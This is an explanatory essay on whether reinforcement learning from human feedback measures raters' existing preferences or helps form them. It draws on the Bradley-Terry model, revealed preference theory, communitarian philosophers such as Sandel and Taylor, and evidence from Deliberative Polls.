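# Does human feedback reveal preferences or shape them?

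## What does learning from human feedback assume about preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Companies use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They then write fluently, but they also reproduce the abuse and falsehoods in that text. RLHF then pushes them towards replies that people judge helpful and harmless. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls it the dominant technique for this purpose.

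Raters (also called annotators or labellers) give the judgements, and each recorded judgement is a label. Training treats a label as a slightly unreliable report of something the rater already valued. Two bodies of work cast doubt on this assumption. Communitarian philosophers hold that people's communities partly constitute what they want, and psychologists have found that people construct many preferences while answering questions about them. If either group is right about raters' judgements, feedback may help form the values that engineers use it to measure.

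### From two replies to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move home to care for a parent. The model produces two replies, one stressing duty to family and the other stressing the person's own plans. Neither is rude or factually wrong, so a rater choosing between them must decide which consideration deserves more weight.

The modern procedure for learning from such choices goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which anyone can recognise but which has no obvious scoring rule.

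Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. In the last stage, GPT-3 wrote replies to further prompts, the reward model scored each reply in place of the human raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept GPT-3's behaviour from changing too much during this stage.

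Learning from human feedback discards some of what raters think. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces on which raters mark how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale of five or eight points, but says developers have commonly reduced the answer to "A" or "B" before fitting the reward model. He also points out that the chosen reply may be a poor one, since it is only better than the alternative on the screen. Christiano and colleagues let contractors declare two clips incomparable, but left those pairs out of the data. With that design, the data would not show that a rater thinks duty and personal plans cannot be weighed on one scale.

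It is also somewhat unclear whose want a label reflects. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user intended, so a click on A may combine a guess about what the stranger intended with the rater's own view of what children owe their parents. Here, "the rater's want" means the rater's preference about which reply a person in that position should get.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, engineers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of the two replies. The chance that a rater chooses A over B is then

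P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half. As A's score rises further above the other, the chance approaches one without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If 75 of 100 raters choose reply A over reply B, the odds are three to one. The formula takes the natural logarithm of the odds to get the score gap, so rA − rB = ln 3, or about 1.10. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For this pair alone, the best-fitting gap is 1.10. A gap of zero predicts an even split and a gap of 3 predicts that 95% choose A, and both make the recorded labels less probable.

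The formula predicts choices only from the gap between two replies' scores. Adding 50 to both scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The formula also assumes that gaps add up. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to a third reply, C, it requires odds of nine to one for A over C, or 90%. Real raters' choices may not fit this pattern.

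A modest gap can have a large effect on the finished system. Three in four raters preferred A, the reply about duty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight of 0.1, the policy that best trades score against penalty favours A by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to one. Almost every user would then get A.

The same 75% could also reflect different patterns among the raters. Three quarters of them might always favour duty while the rest never do, or each might be torn and pick A three times out of four. Telling these apart takes repeated labels from the same person, but Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once, to save money. The inferred preference also depends on how often raters are assumed to answer carelessly. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they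 must choose A about 78% of the time when paying attention to produce an overall 75%, which raises the inferred gap from 1.10 to 1.25.

Strictly, none of this commits an engineer to preferences that exist before the question is asked. One can treat the formula as a summary of how often people click on each option, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends something close to that when it calls the model a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Engineers take on the commitment when they use the scores. Christiano and colleagues interpret the reward as a "latent factor" that explains the judgements, and the last stage of training then optimises for that factor in replies no rater has seen. This makes sense as a way of serving people only if whatever lay behind the old labels still exists, unchanged, when the new replies arrive.

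### An inheritance from economics

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before computer scientists did. In the 1870s, according to the historian of economics Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, they explained demand by utility, meaning felt pleasure and pain, which nobody could observe directly. Their successors in the 1930s kept only the ranking of options from better to worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed starting from what consumers choose, leaving their mental states aside. His approach became known as revealed preference theory. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices, assuming that the choices express it.

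The core assumption is that choices are consistent. If a shopper takes A when B is also available, the shopper should take B only when A is unavailable. This requirement makes sense for choices made on different days only if tastes don't change in between. Suppose a rater prefers a reply about duty to one about personal plans on Monday, then reverses that choice on Friday. She looks inconsistent to an observer who assumes her tastes are fixed, but she may have changed her mind.

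Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, cautions that revealed preference theory is a family of sharply different theories, so saying that RLHF applies Samuelson's doctrine would be too simple. RLHF borrows a more general idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning researchers adopted the practice of inferring preferences from choices and representing them as a single number, with an allowance for noise. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of β times its utility, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options. Choices determine only the product of β and the difference in utility, so if raters choose reply A 75% of the time, they could be careful raters with a mild preference or careless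 raters with a strong one.

Reinforcement learning also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Its methods were developed in control engineering, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. But human preferences drift, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They also mention that a minority of economists see an individual's preferences as always embedded in larger social relations, and note that the RLHF process does not reflect this view.

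RLHF differs from Samuelson's theory of revealed preference in two ways. Samuelson wanted to eliminate hidden mental quantities, but RLHF relies on a hidden quantity, the latent reward. His shoppers also paid for what they chose, whereas a rater who picks reply A does not have to act on it. A label is therefore closer to a survey answer than to a purchase, and is subject to problems that survey researchers know well.

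### What fixed preferences make possible

Engineers have good reasons to keep assuming that raters already prefer one reply before anyone asks them. If they do, that preference is a definite target for the reward model's scores, and it makes sense to call one reward model more accurate than another.

It also lets errors average out. If the true share is 75%, chance will typically move the observed share by about four percentage points with 100 independent labels, and by less than half a point with 10,000. This works only if errors are equally likely in either direction. If raters tend to favour the reply on the left, and A always appears there, more labels will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias towards A.

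Finally, engineers can pool labels from different people and days as evidence of the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues tested a version of this by splitting their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. So the models' predictions do carry over from some raters to others. It is harder to say whether this is because the contractors arrived with similar preferences, since they had all passed the same screening test, worked from detailed instructions and put their questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the paid setting and the identity of the employer influenced the preferences they trained on.

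Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, break the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference about the reply, the task captures it, and combining labels recovers the true signal where people disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of whether raters notice when someone swaps their choices, summarizes the assumption as preferences being "stable, reportable, and aggregable". Ghafouri and colleagues think it plausibly holds where one reply is clearly better, as with an accurate recipe and a garbled one, but see problems where the comparison is unfamiliar or value-laden. The choice between the two replies about the parent is one of these harder comparisons.

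### Four relations between a label and a want

When a rater clicks on a reply, the click can stand in at least four relations to what that rater wants.

RLHF assumes that raters already have preferences and that their labels report them, with some error. For example, a rater who has believed for years that grown children should look after their parents might skim reply A, mistake its tone for scolding, and choose B. Her label misreports her preference but doesn't change it. To check whether the assumption holds for her, a researcher can show her the same pair some weeks later, with the order switched and the wording altered. If she already had the preference, her choices should show a steady tendency and help predict her judgment of related cases.

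**Construction.** Another rater has never thought about the matter. He chooses reply A because something in it reminds him of his grandmother's last years. If the previous task had been about a carer who collapsed from exhaustion, he would have chosen B. He constructs his preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so there is no earlier preference for the label to misreport. The label still carries some information. If he would choose A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that he has a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish him from a rater with a non-attitude, who has no view and clicks because the task requires it. An experiment can test for construction by varying the cues at random and checking whether the answers change with them. Asking twice under identical conditions can mislead, because a person who constructs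 the same answer from the same cues will look like a person who remembered it.

**Causal shaping** occurs when the feedback process changes a preference that existed independently of it. For example, a rater might spend several months working through hundreds of family dilemmas under guidelines that praise respect for the user's own plans. She favours replies like A at first but replies like B by the end, and she still favours replies like B after the contract is over, in conversations with her own brother. Using the finished chatbot might similarly change the preferences of people who never labelled anything. Showing this requires measuring preferences before the work, after it and again some time later, and comparing the results with those of a group that did something else in the meantime. Labels collected only once cannot show it.

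**Constitution.** Suppose raters from one town meet to settle what a chatbot should tell people there who face this choice. After talking it through, each of them holds the resulting view as *ours*, an understanding of what people in this town owe their parents. The discussion is part of what that preference is. A moving film could have led each of them separately to favour reply A, but it could not have given them a view they had reached together. Communitarians usually have in mind something wider than a meeting, namely the language and practices that give "duty to family" its meaning for a person. Experiments can help by showing that a preference fails to appear without the process, but the same is true of ordinary causes. Showing that the process is part of the preference also requires an argument about whether a preference that arose in some other way would still count as the same one.

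Economists call a preference endogenous when it depends on the process under study. A preference is endogenous to the feedback process if that process causally shapes it or constitutes it, or if people construct it from cues supplied by the labelling task.

A single label can involve all four relations. A rater may owe her idea of filial duty to the community that raised her, work out on the spot how it applies to a stranger's situation, press the wrong button, and become slightly more attached to the idea over a week of rating. If 75 of 100 labels favour A, the reward model learns the same gap of 1.10 whichever relations produced them. Evidence for one relation also settles little about the others. Labels that flip when a researcher rewords the question suggest construction, but a person can improvise answers for a year without her values changing. Stable labels are evidence against construction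 and non-attitudes, but they don't rule out constitution, since the convictions people owe most to their community may well be the most stable.

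## What do communitarians mean by saying that community makes up what people want?

Communitarianism began as a criticism of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the most influential modern statement of liberal political philosophy. Rawls held that a just state secures liberties and a fair share of resources so that people can choose how to live. In the 1980s Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor, Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Walzer objected that he had misunderstood how people depend on their communities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, the label came mostly from critics, and none of the four offered a general communitarian theory. Applying their view to a rater's wants therefore means assembling it from arguments that Sandel and Taylor made for other purposes.

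### Sandel on attachments that people discover

In the conclusion of *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel argues that for justice to take priority over every other value, people would have to regard themselves as independent of whatever interests and attachments they have at the moment, and always able to stand back and revise them. On this view, a woman may love her mother deeply, but she would be the same person without that love.

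Sandel distinguishes three conceptions of community. Suppose some brothers and sisters arrange care for their ageing father. On the instrumental conception, they put up with one another for private ends, since each would pay more alone. On the sentimental conception, which Sandel attributes to Rawls, they also care about each other and value the shared work for its own sake, so the community exists in their feelings. Sandel thinks both conceptions assume individuals whose identities don't depend on the community, and differ only over how selfish their aims are. On the constitutive conception, being this man's children is part of who they are. Sandel calls such a tie "an attachment they discover" rather than a relationship they choose.

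If some attachments are like this, a person can't settle what she wants just by choosing. She also has to work out who she is, and others can help. Sandel imagines someone who is unsure which path to take and consults a friend who knows her well. They propose and test competing descriptions of her, and the friend's may be better than her own. He contrasts this with Rawls's account of choosing a plan of life, in which a person ultimately asks which of her desires are strongest. Sandel thinks that someone who only compares the strength of her existing desires never considers whether they are worth having.

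In *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self*, a 1984 article that Farrelly (2004) reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory*, Sandel writes that people can gain some distance from their history by reflecting on it, although the distance is "always precarious and provisional". He thinks that someone incapable of constitutive attachments would have no character or moral depth.

Sandel's argument is less of a threat to RLHF than it first appears, because a rater who discovers an attachment already had it. If she chooses reply A, the one about duty to family, because she has always understood herself as a daughter with obligations, her label reflects a value she held before anyone asked, as RLHF training assumes. Sandel denies that her wants came before her community, but he gives no reason to doubt that they came before the label. Doubting that requires an account in which reflecting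 on a want changes it, such as Taylor's.

### Taylor on putting a want into words

Taylor, in *What Is Human Agency?* (1985), starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Taylor separates two ways of evaluating desires, which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates with someone eating ice cream on a beach. If he picks vanilla over strawberry because he feels like it, he is making a weak evaluation, and he has no reason to stick with vanilla if he feels like strawberry tomorrow. If a child is drowning and he drops the ice cream to help, he is acting on a strong evaluation, because he regards the desire to save the child as worthier than the desire to finish eating, whichever he feels more keenly. If he stopped caring about drowning children, he couldn't treat that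 as a change of taste.

Strong evaluations give people standards for judging their own desires and help define who they are. In *Strong Evaluations*, Chernilo quotes Taylor's statement that "our identity is defined by our fundamental evaluations".

They also depend on language, because people make them using contrasts such as noble and base or brave and cowardly, and nobody can see an act as cowardly without some idea of courage. People often begin with only a vague sense of what matters. Taylor claims that putting this sense into words changes it, because the words they find shape what they desire or hold important. His example is a man struggling with his weight, who at first sees this as a matter of dignity and degradation. Someone then persuades him that it is only a question of getting more satisfaction overall, and Taylor says that this changes the struggle itself.

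One way to test whether the man's desire has changed, or only its description, is to ask what would satisfy him. Suppose a pill let him eat whatever he liked and stay thin. It would give him everything he was after if he wanted only the most satisfaction, but not if he wanted to stop being ruled by his appetite. These are therefore two different wants, and the idea of dignity is part of the second. A persuasive friend may have caused him to drop that idea, which is causal shaping. But the idea was constitutive of his original want, because without it he would have wanted something else.

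Taylor thinks descriptions of wants can be more or less faithful, and some are self-deceiving, so people cannot make their wants into anything they like by redescribing them. In an interview with DeSouza (2018), he contrasts morality with reports such as "that's a red house", where the words capture the thought completely. He says that many feelings and moral ideas "only get properly defined through expression", and that people go back and forth between words and examples of how to live without reaching a final version.

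A formulation can be unfaithful only if something already exists for it to misrepresent. Taylor's view therefore falls between the assumption that labels record settled preferences and the idea that raters make up their preferences on the spot. A rater may feel uneasy about reply B, the one about personal plans, without being able to say why. If she has to choose between "cold" and "realistic" on the rating form, her choice may partly determine what her unease is. A different form might have led her to a different version, and neither version need be a mistake.

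In the same essay, Taylor discusses a case very close to the choice between the two replies, Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the French Resistance. Sartre used the example to argue that people must sometimes choose with no standard to guide them. Taylor answers that the young man faces a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If his choice created the claims, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them no longer binding. Chernilo explains that Taylor thinks people ordinarily live with several such goods, none of which always outranks the others. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this. Raters who feel both claims strongly may split evenly between A and B, and so may raters who care about neither. In both cases the fitted gap between the scores is zero.

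### Meanings and goods that nobody holds alone

So far, the want belongs to one person, and only the words for it come from other people. Taylor had argued for a deeper dependence on community in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). Marking a piece of paper counts as voting only within a practice whose participants distinguish a free choice from a forced one and a decision from a mere show of opinion. These distinctions belong to the practice, and no single voter could hold them privately. Sharing them doesn't require agreement, since bitter opponents can both understand what a vote is.

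Taylor complained that political scientists who surveyed individuals' attitudes missed these shared meanings, because people need the meanings to have the attitudes at all. Labels have the same limitation. If 100 raters are asked what a grown child owes a parent and 75 choose A, the data show how opinion divides but not the common understanding of "owing" that allows the raters to disagree.

People can also share something in a stronger sense. In *Cross-Purposes* (1989), Taylor imagines two neighbours who have each noticed the fine weather. When one mentions it over the fence, they begin attending to it together, which is more than each knowing that the other has noticed it. Taylor thinks conversation regularly turns matters that are *for me and for you* into matters that are *for us*.

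Taylor applies this thought to value in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990). Economists call a dam a public good because nobody could build it alone and it protects everyone at once, but its value is still just the sum of the benefits to each household. He argues that some goods can't be divided this way. One is a culture that makes certain ways of living intelligible. Others are relationships, such as friendship or equality between citizens, which exist only where the people involved share an understanding of their worth. Loyalty within a family seems to be a good of this second kind, since there would be little of it among sisters who each privately valued it but believed that the others did not.

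None of this favours reply A over reply B, because if community makes up what people want, it also makes up their desire for independence. A rater who thinks people should be free to pursue their own plans learned that ideal from a society. Taylor makes this point in his essay *Atomism*, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that liberal freedom itself depends on a society that promotes freedom and diversity.

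### Four readings of "social constitution"

The general thesis that participation in society makes people what they are is ambiguous. Cohen (1999), in *Communitarianism, 'Social Constitution,' and Autonomy*, distinguishes four readings by asking two questions. The first is whether community makes someone a person at all, meaning a moral agent, or makes them the particular person they are. The second is whether community only brings this about or must also sustain it.

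| | Community as the origin | Community as the continuing support |
|---|---|---|
| **Of personhood as such** | *Genetic general*: nobody becomes a person without others. Rawls and many other liberals accept this; natural-rights theorists probably do not. | *Sustaining general*: someone who leaves all community stops being a person. Liberals reject this. |
| **Of the particular person** | *Genetic particular*: upbringing makes people who they are. Liberals can accept this. | *Sustaining particular*: community determines a person's characteristics at every moment. Liberals reject this. |

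The genetic particular reading is close to common sense. Cohen points out that John Locke, whom communitarians often accuse of treating people as isolated atoms, thought that children are born as blank slates. Rawls wrote that a social order "shapes the wants and aspirations" of its citizens. If communitarians mean only this, they don't disagree with him.

The sustaining particular reading implies that people could never step outside their social roles. Cohen doubts that any communitarian believes this. MacIntyre calls people co-authors of their own stories, Sandel allows that they help to shape their identities, and Taylor says people can always think beyond their contemporaries. Cohen also mentions a milder version, in which community doesn't determine people but they need it to stay as they are. He finds this version too vague to assess until someone explains how it works.

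The remaining reading is the sustaining general one, which Cohen thinks communitarians state most often. MacIntyre, for instance, argues that Sophocles' Philoctetes, whose companions left him on a desert island for ten years, lost his status as a human being when he lost their company. Cohen replies that a month's camping alone leaves a person intact, and that someone might leave a degraded society precisely to keep her humanity. Taylor (1991), in *The Ethics of Authenticity*, holds that our conversations with the people who matter to us continue within us for life. Cohen observes that, if so, a person may need community at first but can carry it with her after she leaves. He concludes that communitarians waver in their writings between the two genetic readings, which many liberals share, and a stronger one that is hard to believe.

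Cohen's objections to the claim about personhood are strong, but that claim has little to do with wants, since a rater can remain a person while everything she wants changes. The mild reading that Cohen set aside is closest to the question of what raters want, and Taylor's work suggests the explanation it lacked. A person can want to be a good vassal only where there are lords, oaths and a recognised way of serving. When the practice disappears, she may still admire vassals, but she can no longer aim to be one. So a community can sustain a particular want without determining who will have it. This version is plausible partly because it is modest enough that, as Cohen noted, liberals could accept it if someone made sense of it.

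### From a community to a discussion

Even if all of this is right, it does not follow that a particular discussion helps make up a particular want. A rater's idea of filial duty may depend on the language and practices she grew up with, but it is a separate question whether an afternoon's conversation with other raters is part of her preference for reply A. Similarly, every English sentence depends on the English language, but it need not depend on one particular English lesson.

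A shared understanding can leave many questions open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in East Asian societies influenced by Confucianism widely hold that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore have laws that require children to support their parents financially, whereas South Korea and Hong Kong have relied more on tax breaks and housing benefits. People in all these places could agree about the duty and still disagree about what a chatbot should tell someone whose parent is ill.

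Scale is a further difficulty. Sandel argues, in the article that Farrelly reprints, that even the United States proved too large to cultivate the shared self-understandings that constitutive community requires, except at moments such as war. Communitarians also exclude contingent associations, such as the encyclopedia's example of a golf club. Contractors who work from the same guidelines and never meet again seem to have a weaker claim to being a constitutive community than a golf club does.

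The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987) that both Rousseau and Rawls treat citizens as if they knew what they wanted before discussing anything. Manin thinks people start with some preferences and information, but that these are incomplete and often conflict. Hearing other points of view helps them clarify their preferences and sometimes leads them to change their aims. He concludes that a decision is legitimate because everyone was able to take part in forming it, not because it matches what they already wanted.

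Seyla Benhabib develops this idea in *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* (1996). She thinks people can reach a coherent ranking of the options only after deliberating, because no one can foresee all the perspectives from which others will view the question. Economic models of politics, by contrast, assume that citizens begin with such a ranking. Deliberation also requires people to justify their views in public, which forces them to consider what would count as a reason for someone else. "Because she is my mother" may be enough in private, but in a meeting about what a chatbot should tell strangers, the speaker has to give a reason that applies to mothers and children in general.

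Jürgen Habermas links conversation to wants more directly. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he argues that people interpret their needs in the light of cultural values. Those values belong to shared traditions, so nobody can revise them alone. Raters who want to reconsider what "duty to family" should mean have to do it with others who use the phrase. In later work, Habermas distinguishes pragmatic questions, where people take their aims as given and look for means, from ethical ones, where they ask who they are and who they want to be. Deliberation affects the will most deeply when the question is ethical.

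Habermas agrees with communitarians only in part, though. He criticises them for treating politics as a community's effort to understand itself, because he thinks citizens also need fair compromises and rules that outsiders could accept. According to Chernilo, Taylor objects in turn that theories based on fair procedure, such as Habermas's, depend on ideals like freedom and universal benevolence that defenders of these theories can't openly acknowledge.

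Manin and Benhabib mostly describe causal effects of deliberation. It brings information, exposes conflicts and prompts people to think again, but a rater could get much of this by reading a good book on family care. If she ended up with the same preference for the same reasons, the discussion would have been one of several ways to reach it. Even if Benhabib is right that people rarely reach a coherent view alone, the discussion would still only have helped to produce that view.

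Manin's claim about legitimacy is stronger, but deliberation could be part of what gives a decision its authority without being part of what any participant wants. In the same way, the fact that an election makes someone president doesn't mean that voting is part of each voter's preference between the candidates.

Habermas establishes more. If people must revise a shared value together, then the revised value cannot exist without some joint process. But that process is usually long and involves many people, and it seldom depends on one meeting. Taylor's claim about wording has a similar limit. A discussion may be where a rater first finds the words that settle what she wants. But if she could have found them in a novel, then the words are part of her want and the discussion was only where she happened to find them.

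The step from community to discussion does succeed for one narrower kind of want. Suppose the members of a group want to act on what they have worked out together, *because* they worked it out together. Each wants to keep to a common understanding, and the discussion is part of what makes it common. If each had reached the same verdict alone, there would have been no common understanding to keep to. Taylor's neighbours at the fence are the model for this case. Here discussion does help constitute the want, but most of what people take away from a meeting will not be like this. How much we can learn about the difference from experiments on deliberation is a separate, empirical question.

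### Can people stand back from what made them?

Liberals have mostly accepted that wants have social origins but denied that this settles what people should do about them. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1990), Joel Feinberg calls it absurd to suppose that each person's character forms independently of social groups, and denies that liberals think so. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he explains how people shaped by others can still govern themselves. Reflection has to start from some convictions, and a child gets her first ones from other people. She gradually uses some of them to examine the rest. If her parents taught her that children should care for their parents, that doesn't make the belief false or give it authority over her, so she still has to ask whether it is right.

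Will Kymlicka made a similar case in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), arguing that liberals don't need to imagine a self with no attachments. When people reconsider their lives, they compare one set of commitments with another, and some commitments always stay in place while they examine others. What matters to liberals, as the encyclopedia quotes him, is that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". The entry gives the example of an oppressed woman who has inherited a certain understanding of what makes a good wife and mother. She may find that she holds it deeply and still conclude that she should reject it. Kymlicka also pressed Sandel on his concession that people take part in shaping their identities. If they can redefine who they are, Sandel's position looks much closer to the liberal one.

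Communitarians answer, first, that people use standards they did not invent to revise their ends. A woman who rejects her inherited role appeals to ideals of dignity or equality that she also learned from others. Kymlicka accepts this and says that culture supplies the options that give her choice meaning, though she can still choose among them.

A second answer is that choice may matter less than liberals suppose. People don't usually choose to love their parents, and it would be odd to think less of their love for that reason. Constant scrutiny would also harm some attachments, such as a marriage in which the partners kept questioning whether they trusted each other. Liberals can grant this too, since Kymlicka asks only that people be *able* to re-examine an end when they need to.

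Communitarians do better to argue that people cannot revise some of their attachments. The encyclopedia gives the example of a psychoanalyst who says that, at least in some cases, a person cannot shed her attachment to her mother, and that trying to may seriously harm her. This could well be true, and it would refute the claim that people can revise all their ends. But a rater could not tell from it which reply to choose. A rater may be unable to stop loving her mother and still believe that a stranger should not give up a career to provide care.

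Cohen (2000), in *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?*, adds an objection to communitarianism. Communitarians say that liberals misdescribe people as separate choosers, and they also complain that modern society has become individualist. But if society makes people what they are and society is individualist, the liberal description should fit its members. Communitarians might reply that people have a deeper desire for community, but Cohen asks where that desire comes from. If it doesn't come from the individualist society, then part of the self is independent of community. Communitarians could point to older traditions that survive within a modern society, and people do belong to several communities at once. Even so, the objection is a reason not to tell a rater who prefers B that her community has given her a truer preference for A.

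The philosophical argument had largely died down by the early 1990s, although Walzer (1990) expected communitarian criticism to keep returning, with small victories each time. The liberals had the stronger argument about authority, because an inherited want can be mistaken and people can often revise it. But they did not show that wants exist before or apart from any community, and most of them had stopped trying to. Whether feedback finds wants or forms them depends on how those wants come to exist, and the two sides are fairly close on that point.

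### What would have to be true of a rater

Communitarian arguments barely apply to a contractor who works alone and picks reply A because she finds its tone pleasant. She is making a weak evaluation, like the man choosing vanilla, and might just as easily pick B tomorrow. The arguments also don't apply to a rater who has no view of his own and picks A because he guesses that the user wants to hear about duty. His label records his estimate of what someone else wants, however his community has shaped him.

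Another rater grew up in a three-generation household. She chooses A because she thinks a child who neglects a parent fails at something important, and she could not explain what she means without the idea of duty she learned there. Taylor's account fits her well, because her community supplied part of what she wants. But it did so years before she saw the two replies, so her label can still record a preference she already had. An engineer can accept all of Taylor's account and still treat her click as a somewhat noisy measurement.

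For the strong claim to apply, the process of giving feedback would have to be part of what the rater wants. She would have to judge the replies by their worth and speak as a member of a group to which the question belongs. The group would have to discuss the question, and she would have to prefer A as what its members now understand themselves to owe their parents, so that her preference would have been different if she had reached the same verdict alone. The people of a town deciding what a chatbot should say there could meet these conditions, and so could the members of a congregation. If a researcher had collected their labels a week before they met, some members might already have favoured A for good reasons. But those labels could not have measured the view the members later held in common, because that view did not yet exist.

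## Does group deliberation create preferences or uncover them?

Suppose 100 townspeople meet to discuss what a chatbot should tell people in their town. Beforehand, 50 of them prefer reply A, the one about duty to a parent. By the end, 25 of the others prefer it too. The discussion may have uncovered what those 25 would have wanted anyway if they had known more and thought harder. Or it may have created a preference they did not have before, by shaping an earlier preference, supplying the cues from which they constructed one, or becoming part of what they now want.

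Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, give a precise version of the view that deliberation uncovers preferences. They define a person's full-consideration attitude as the one she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and take it as an axiom that this attitude best fits her values and interests. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attitude's "appropriateness" is 1 minus its distance from the full-consideration attitude. If a resident's support for A is 0.4 and her full-consideration attitude is 0.7, her current attitude scores 0.7. If discussion moves her support to 0.6, the score rises to 0.9. But nobody can observe the full-consideration attitude. Luskin and colleagues assume it exists, and someone who thinks discussion creates preferences can reject that assumption.

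If discussion uncovers preferences, groups drawn at random from the same public should end with similar average views, regardless of who speaks first. Members of a group may still disagree, because people with different values reach different views even after full consideration. If discussion creates preferences, each group's average should depend on who is in the group, what they say and in what order.

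Neither prediction is decisive. Chance alone makes groups differ. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages of random groups of ten will have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Groups may also reach different conclusions because each has heard only some of the arguments. And groups from a single culture may create the same preference because they have the same ideas to draw on.

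### What changes in a Deliberative Poll

Much of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with a neutral moderator, question panels of experts with competing views, and then answer the interview questions again.

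*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a poll meant to show what the whole public would think under good conditions, which applies the uncovering view to a country. In the poll, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online in 104 groups with an automated moderator. Their opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. Both views predict such changes, so the number of changes doesn't help us choose between them.

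How people's rankings fit together is more informative. Suppose the town can have its chatbot stress duty, present both sides, or stress personal plans. These options fall on a line, with "both sides" in the middle. A resident's ranking is single-peaked on that line if she likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. A single-peaked ranking with duty first must put "both sides" second and plans last. A resident who can't stand a chatbot that won't take a side might instead rank duty first, plans second and "both sides" last, which is not single-peaked. Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked on this line.

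Single-peakedness matters because it prevents majority preferences from forming a cycle. Suppose a third of residents rank duty first, both sides second and plans third. Another third rank both sides first, plans second and duty third, and the rest rank plans first, duty second and both sides third. Two thirds then prefer duty to both sides, two thirds prefer both sides to plans, and two thirds prefer plans to duty, so every option loses to another. This cannot happen if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. The median resident's favourite then beats every alternative.

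*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measured how close groups came to this condition by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. Across 13 issues in nine Deliberative Polls, the share rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention and did not rise on three prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, came in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. Their options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing.

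After deliberating, more participants disagreed along the same dimension, but agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

Learning could explain this. Someone who finds out that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive can rank the three using values she already holds. In the ten cases where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 0.15 among participants who finished well informed and by only 0.05 among the rest. But List and colleagues also think that when the options have no natural order, participants construct a shared one. Someone who starts to see electricity as a trade-off between cost and the environment has a new way to compare the options, and her ranking may depend on it.

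The final rankings in two of their polls, run for the Texas electricity companies SWEPCO and CPL, can be roughly compared because participants in both ranked the same four options: conservation, new fossil-fuel plants, new wind or solar plants, and buying power from elsewhere. Before deliberation, wind and solar would have beaten every other option in both polls. Afterwards, conservation would have, and about half the participants in each poll ranked it first.

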